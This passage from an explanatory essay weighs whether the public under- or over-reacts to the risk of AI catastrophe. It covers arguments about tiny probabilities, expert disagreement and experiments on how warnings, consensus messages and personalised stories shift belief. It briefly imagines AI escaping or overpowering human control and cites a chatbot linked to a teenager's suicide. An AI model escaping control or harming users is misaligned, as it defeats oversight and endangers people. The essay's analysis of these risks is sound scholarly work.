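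But always acting on tiny probabilities of huge payoffs leads to strange results. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes someone who accepts a series of trades, each of which makes the happy life on offer ten times as long and cuts the chance of getting it by 0.1%. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, her chance of getting anything is less than one in a billion trillion, and she dies soon afterwards, having given up an almost certain ten billion happy years. In a similar story, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days. If only expected value matters, a big enough promise always justifies paying.

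Some philosophers respond by rejecting the first step. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Nicholas Smith had proposed a milder view in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), that people may ignore such probabilities but don't have to. Everyday decisions give some support to ignoring small risks. Martin Smith, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, points out that he wouldn't seriously consider the risk of causing a fatal crash when deciding whether to make a short, familiar drive.

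If they are right, treating a small chance of AI catastrophe as zero might not be a mistake, provided the chance is small enough. Kosonen collects several answers to how small it would have to be.

| Who | Largest chance to ignore | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 18th-century naturalist | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man will die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet, 18th-century mathematician | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which keeps nobody awake |
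| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Between the chances of 50 and 51 tails in a row |

None of these thresholds would justify ignoring the usual estimates for AI. A 5% chance is 500 times Buffon's threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times. Kosonen cites a deliberately conservative estimate of at least one in 1,000 for an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, which is still ten times Buffon's threshold.

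A sceptic could bring any risk under the threshold by dividing it into small enough pieces. Spread evenly over a century, a 5% chance comes to about one in 730,000 on any given day, which both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. Kosonen considers a better rule that avoids this problem. It ranks every possible outcome from worst to best and ignores only the unlikely extremes at each end. She argues that extinction would fall between those extremes, because some futures could be worse, such as one full of lasting suffering, many could be better, and neither kind is very unlikely. Extinction would therefore count even if its own probability were tiny.

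The reply that 5% isn't tiny works only against someone who accepts a figure of roughly that size. Suppose an engineer has thought hard about AI and puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion. He can say that, at that figure, the argument for giving AI priority rests on the sort of tiny probability that leads people to pay the stranger. By his own standard he isn't underreacting, but he has to explain why his figure is nearly four million times lower than that of the superforecasters, who were the most sceptical group.

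Even if the risk of AI catastrophe is 10%, a single voter or donor is very unlikely to affect it, and someone who ignores tiny probabilities could decide that there is no point in trying. Kosonen replies that people can ask what they could achieve together. If a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster, they may together give up a good chance of preventing it. Having little influence is also no reason to be unconcerned, since people worry about plenty of things they can't change, including their parents' health.

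Thorstad (2023) rejects the second step, or at least the largest numbers behind it, arguing in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that common estimates of the value of preventing extinction are much too high. These estimates often count the risk over the whole future instead of the risk in one period, overlook the other dangers humanity would still face, and neglect how populations change.

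If humanity has a constant chance d of dying out in each later century, it will last an average of about 1/d centuries after surviving this one. That is 1,000 centuries if d is 0.1%, but only five if d is 20%. Someone who expects many deadly risks in the future should therefore place less value on surviving this century. This weakens the case for giving AI priority over everything else, but someone who cares only about people alive today could ignore this dispute and still find a 5% chance of their deaths alarming.

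In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that both acting on tiny probabilities and ignoring them have troubling results, so philosophers probably won't settle the matter soon. The dispute hardly matters for most of the public, who typically give pollsters probabilities of 5% or more, far above the tiny ones at issue.

### When experts disagree

A person with no training in computing can't check the arguments about AI. Experts can, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from zero to 100%. She might reason that she should follow the experts on technical questions, but that they disagree on this one and she can't tell which of them are right. It seems to follow that she should suspend judgement, and that someone with no opinion about a danger has no reason to be concerned about it.

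Most of this is sensible, but the last step doesn't follow. Suspending judgement about whether something will happen is different from thinking it unlikely. If two doctors disagree about whether a lump is dangerous, a patient who can't choose between them asks for a test rather than concluding that she is fine.

She could also average the experts' estimates, but that can suggest more knowledge than the experts have. If 19 experts say zero and one says 100%, the average is 5%, which none of them believes. And if all the estimates are guesses, their average is a guess too. People also face many alarming claims that at least one expert is certain about, and they can't attend to them all.

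She often doesn't need to choose an estimate, because disagreement over it affects only some decisions. The rule from the game sets the largest share of what she has that she should give up to halve the risk.

| Source of estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Most she should give up to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 median | 0.38% | 0.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 median | 5% | 2.6% |
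| AI researchers, 2024 median | 10% | 5.3% |
| AI researchers, 2024 mean | 18.3% | 10.1% |

The groups answered slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, every estimate in the table is high enough to justify spending 0.1% of what she has to halve the risk, and none is high enough to justify spending 20%. She needs to know which experts to trust only if the cost is in between. She also needs to know whether the measure would halve the risk, and experts disagree about that too.

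Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that when experts disagree more but their average estimate stays the same, the true risk is more likely to be very high. Suppose ten experts all put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. In another panel, nine say 1% and one says 41%, which also averages 5%. If each expert in the second panel is equally likely to be right, there is a 10% chance that the risk is 41%.

With the second panel, the risk is also more likely to be very low, and someone who had to decide at once should treat the two panels alike. The right choice can differ if she can find out more first. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk but use up 10% of everything she has. With the first panel, she should turn it down. With the second, if research could show in time which expert was right, she should wait and take the precaution only if the risk proved to be 41%. In that case she would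 keep 90% of everything instead of an average of 59%. She has a one in ten chance of gaining those 31 points, so the research would be worth about 3% of everything she has.

A layperson who is unsure because experts disagree has good reason to support further research, such as independent tests of new systems, and less reason to campaign for an expensive halt to AI development. If she does neither and gives the subject no further thought, she is underreacting to the evidence, unless she thinks nobody could learn more from research before it is too late to act.

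### Whether the public worries too much

Some people, including many AI researchers, think the public makes the opposite mistake and worries too much because of films or misunderstandings of the technology. Probability neglect could add to the worry of anyone who can picture a catastrophe.

Compared with expert estimates, many members of the public seem too pessimistic. The median American's estimate in 2023 was 15%, three times the researchers' median and about 40 times the superforecasters'. In 2026, 17% of Americans thought destruction almost certain, whereas in 2023 only about 5% of researchers had put the chance above 70%. The questions differed, and the incidents of 2026 may have raised researchers' estimates too, but people who are nearly certain of disaster are probably more common among the public than among researchers.

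Overreacting could do harm, because slowing AI might delay useful inventions. If a one-year delay cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save an average of eight million of the eight billion people alive. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI would otherwise have helped medicine prevent a tenth of those deaths, the delay would result in six million more deaths. On these invented figures, the delay is barely worthwhile. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for the whole risk would probably reject the delay, because one year is unlikely to remove more than a quarter of that risk.

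If concern means worry, it is therefore hard to argue that concern is too low. Nearly three quarters of Americans are already concerned, and most experts' estimates would justify at least some concern. Campaigners who want the remaining Americans to worry have to show that these people are mistaken about the evidence, and some of the unconcerned may agree with the superforecasters.

The premise is easier to defend if it is about priority, since only 6% of voters named AI as a top issue. But a low ranking doesn't always mean neglect. Few voters would name aircraft safety, and they can reasonably leave it to governments, which regulate aircraft closely. No comparable rules require AI companies to stop when their systems prove unsafe.

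This is the best evidence of an underreaction. Doubt about whether catastrophe will happen explains little of that underreaction, because voters who think extinction is likely give AI almost as little priority as everyone else. Like the students who didn't know how many chips they needed, some of these voters may be convinced of the danger but unsure what would be enough to prevent it, and may hope that someone else will contribute.

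## What changes people's belief and concern

If doubt stops people worrying about AI catastrophe, reasons and evidence should change their minds, and a story that only makes the danger feel close should have much less effect. This is the fifth premise of the claim about AI. Researchers can test it by showing people different messages and then asking them questions.

A message can change how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is, how close the danger feels, or what they want the government to do about it, without changing all three. No published experiment on AI catastrophe appears to have compared how evidence and stories affect all three. Existing experiments each cover part of this question, and several had no control group.

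### What arguments do to people's estimates

Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes an early study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks. She showed each of ten news articles and videos about AI, including a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, to 50 American or Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

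That is a large change for one article or video, but everyone in the study saw a warning. Some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and without a control group we can't tell how many. Georgiadis also didn't check whether the change lasted. Videos raised estimates more than articles did, which is slight evidence that vivid warnings have more effect.

The Observatory later measured concern as well as belief. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that an item from *The Economist* raised people's median concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and suggests that trust in the source may explain the increase.

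Plain arguments had much less effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI* describes a poll in which Americans estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. About 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%.

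One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. Like the others, it opened with the claim that AI might threaten humanity, but the rest was only about how AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it the third most compelling, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. AI Impacts calls the poll casual and did not check it carefully for errors. Still, if people find an argument about music as persuasive as one about extinction, a good part of what they report after reading an argument must be politeness or noise.

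The effect reversed when people also saw objections. In a first round of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. This could be reasonable, though a commenter on the post called it embarrassing. Someone whose estimate already reflected the argument for a danger learns only the objections, so she should lower her estimate. The 2023 median of 15% among Americans suggests that many people have taken in the warnings without hearing the objections.

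The audience at the Harvard event also heard both sides, and their estimates rose. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for about 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then spent 35 minutes raising objections. Unlike the people in the first AI Impacts round, the audience heard each objection answered. This could explain the difference, though the two groups also differed in most other ways.

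The rise at Harvard was also smaller than the change in the median from 50% to 70% suggests. The audience chose from seven ranges, and the middle person moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. If we count each answer as the midpoint of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could compare, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. About 180 people attended, so these figures leave out about half of the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that people who had just listened to a warning may have felt pressure to agree with it. Soares co-wrote the paper, and the study had no control group.

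The best-designed test of warnings is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

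People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one than the control group did. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31 points, which was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many comparisons they had planned. They report no similar rise in how likely people thought a catastrophe was in the next ten years.

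People can think AI is capable of ending humanity without expecting it to. Among those who rejected the 2023 warning about extinction, only 5% said AI wasn't capable of it, so headlines that raise its perceived capability may address a doubt that few people have. The capability question was also imprecise, because its wording combined the two beliefs: how likely was it that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem? The likelihood question covered only ten years, so someone who became convinced that catastrophe would come in 2060 would have had no reason to change her answer.

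Participants in all groups thought existential risks were less likely than present harms such as bias and misinformation, but rated the two about equal in impact. They probably did not think misinformation was as bad as human extinction. They may have given the top rating to anything serious, which would leave only the likelihood ratings to distinguish the two kinds of risk.

### Telling people what experts think

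Climate campaigners have tried to reduce doubt by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this message on about 1,100 Americans. People who read it raised their estimate of how many scientists agreed by about 13 percentage points. The researchers called the belief that scientists agree a "gateway belief", arguing that people who learn of the agreement become surer that climate change is happening, then worry more and support action more.

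Dan Kahan, a law professor who studied how people interpret science, reanalysed van der Linden and colleagues' data in 2017. He objected that people who had read the message hardly differed from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. They replied that their theory predicts small, indirect effects, which come from changing what people believe about scientists.

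Larger experiments have since partly supported both sides. In a 2024 study, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested the consensus message on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. It raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by nearly half a standard deviation. Belief in climate change and worry about it rose by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and support for public action hardly changed. Some participants also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, which had no further effect.

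Even when nearly all experts agree, telling people so mainly corrects their beliefs about what experts think. For AI, the only published test of such a message appears to be the AI Impacts poll. One of its eleven arguments was that experts see a substantial chance of human extinction, with 5% as an example. That argument did worse than any other at raising people's estimates of the chance of extinction.

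A reader of the poll suggested one explanation, that an expert figure of 5% may have made many participants think they were too worried. Before they saw any argument, their average estimate was 24% and their median was 11%. The next table shows what would happen if people gave the experts' figure the same weight as their own.

| Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 3% |
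| 11% | 8% |
| 24% | 14.5% |

The message would raise the estimates of the firmest doubters, the people the fifth premise is about, and lower everyone else's. The average could therefore fall even if the message did exactly what an honest campaigner wanted. To detect this, researchers would need to look at the doubters separately, but the poll had only about 45 people for each argument, too few to divide up.

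The climate message relies on near-unanimity, but AI researchers' estimates range from 0% to 100%. A campaigner could instead point out that half of those who answered in 2023 gave an estimate of at least 5%. This could influence people who think no serious researcher believes in the danger, but it would not help those who already know that experts disagree and are waiting for them to settle the matter.

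*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because sceptical experts haven't heard the arguments, but it could equally be because they found the first few weak and had little reason to read more.

Critics could also attack the 5% figure. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. A newspaper reader who sees the figure and then van Erven's criticism is in much the same position as the 40 people who read an argument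 followed by objections. Most of those 40 who changed their minds became less worried.

### Making use of doubt

Campaigners may be able to persuade people to act without removing their doubt. In 2011 Thomas Morton and colleagues published two experiments, with about 200 people in all, on how to present uncertain climate predictions. More uncertain predictions made people less willing to change their behaviour when the message stressed that losses might occur, but more willing when it stressed that losses might not occur. In the second experiment, the increase seemed to happen because uncertainty made people who read the hopeful message feel more able to make a difference.

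For AI, this would mean saying that humanity has a good chance of avoiding catastrophe, instead of saying that there is a 10% chance of extinction. Both statements can be true. The first could give a voter who doubts that extinction will happen, but fears it might, a reason to support safety rules. It could easily have the opposite effect on someone who already thinks the danger is imaginary, because it seems to confirm that belief.

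Morton and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and their groups were small, so their result is only suggestive. Still, it counts against a simple version of the fifth premise, in which doubt always holds people back until evidence removes it.

### Stories that make a danger feel close

The As-If Machine is a program that helps people write stories about their own lives in an imagined future. Participants answer questions about themselves, and the program writes an opening that fits their circumstances. They continue the story, and whenever they pause, the program suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

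Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the program in two experiments. In the first, 333 people used it for about six minutes to write about having to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. Another 331 read a professionally written story about a girl cured of cancer by new research, and 343 used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but concerned a cyberattack on satellites. The table gives the program's advantage in standard deviations.

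| Topic | Compared with | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Professional story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Satellite attack | Professional story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The program made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed people's views on policy much more for satellites. For science funding, the change of 0.10 could be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected something like this because people's views on satellites are less polarised. They also measured attitudes better the second time, with seven questions instead of two, so part of the difference may come from the better measure.

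The program also had a larger effect on people who said they knew little about science funding. Compared with the professional story, it raised their closeness by 0.55 standard deviations and their policy support by 0.32. Among the rest, closeness rose by 0.16 and support hardly changed.

AI catastrophe resembles satellites in that few people know the arguments about it, and science funding in that liberals and conservatives have moved apart on it since 2023. If politics matters more than familiarity, a personal story about AI could feel very close to the reader without changing their views on regulation.

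These experiments changed attitudes substantially without presenting new evidence, but they don't show that doubters can be persuaded without reasons, because participants had little cause to doubt the dangers. Governments have often cut research budgets, and hackers have attacked many other systems. Participants needed help to see what such events would mean for their own commute or their own doctor, and the program gave it. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity doubts the danger itself, and might enjoy writing science fiction about it for six minutes without believing it.

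The experiments also focused on closeness and policy attitudes, so they don't show whether participants came to think a satellite attack was more likely. Trope and Liberman would expect them to, since making an event feel closer in one way should make it feel closer in the others. In a statistical analysis, closeness accounted for more than half of the program's effect on attitudes, but Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't assign closeness at random and point out that something else could have changed both closeness and attitudes.

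Extinction would also be awkward to write about, because participants' stories would have to end with their own deaths. The program would probably work better for a permanent loss of human control, which participants could imagine living through.

### Which messages people choose

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings about AI would lead people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one that would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition, and the one that would make them least likely.

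Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and never did well, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though they also describe a disaster that few people expect to experience. These weapons exist, and governments have used some of them, so we would expect this difference if doubt is part of why extinction messages do poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current worries about global security also helped the messages about weapons.

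The method shows which messages people prefer, but not how much effect any of them would have. Someone could rank the extinction messages last and still be more willing to sign a petition after reading them than before. To measure this effect, the researchers would have needed a group that read no messages.

The results also support campaigning on everyday harms, a strategy the researchers argue for and had reasons to favour, since they work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. This doesn't invalidate the figures, but it makes an independent repeat more valuable. The researchers say they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations in the case of AI. They also accept that anger about chatbots and children could end in age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about catastrophe.

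Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about catastrophe and warning about the harm that AI already does. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who had read about catastrophe were about as worried by present harms as everyone else. Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test some critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does.

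Convincing people that an AI catastrophe is more likely may not make AI much more of a priority for them either. In The Argument's 2026 poll, voters who thought extinction likely were barely more likely than others to name AI as a top issue. Messages about jobs might raise AI's priority faster without changing people's doubts about extinction.

### When a vivid story misleads

A story can make people believe something more strongly than the evidence supports. Its writer decides what happens, so it adds no data, but people judge events more likely when examples come to mind easily. Trippenbach and colleagues openly rely on this tendency. They say that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot probably makes people think such cases are more common than they are, and they recommend using real stories of harm to make AI more salient, however common the harm is. The same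 method would raise concern about a danger that didn't exist. This objection is more pressing for The As-If Machine, because its code is public and it can write a different story for every reader.

Campaigners can reply that abstract descriptions aren't neutral, since people may underestimate a risk they have only heard described abstractly. A story can also give a reader new information. She might be 90% sure that AI has no workable way to overpower humanity, and think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it does have one. Her overall estimate is then 2%. If a well-researched story describes a plausible route she hadn't thought of, she might become only 50% sure that no route exists, and her estimate should rise to 10%.

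This reply defends a limited use of stories. The woman has learned that something is possible. Someone who already knew of the route should not change his estimate, however gripping the plot, and she should not become surer each time she hears the same route described. The story also has to be accurate about what AI systems can do, and thriller writers don't have to make it so.

At Harvard, people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, while those who had read a great deal raised theirs by 3. The As-If Machine also had a larger effect on people who were unfamiliar with the topic. These results fit the campaigners' reply that people are learning and the objection that they are being carried away equally well, since people who know little about a subject have the most to learn and are also the easiest to mislead.

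Researchers could test whether people learn from stories or just react to their vividness by giving everyone two equally vivid stories in varying order, one in which AI escapes human control and one in which engineers notice the problem and fix it. People who learn from the stories should end up with about the same estimate of the risk whichever they read first. If people's estimates depend mainly on the story they read last, they are reacting to vividness, and a campaigner who raised concern with a vivid story could expect that concern to fall once people heard a vivid, reassuring one.
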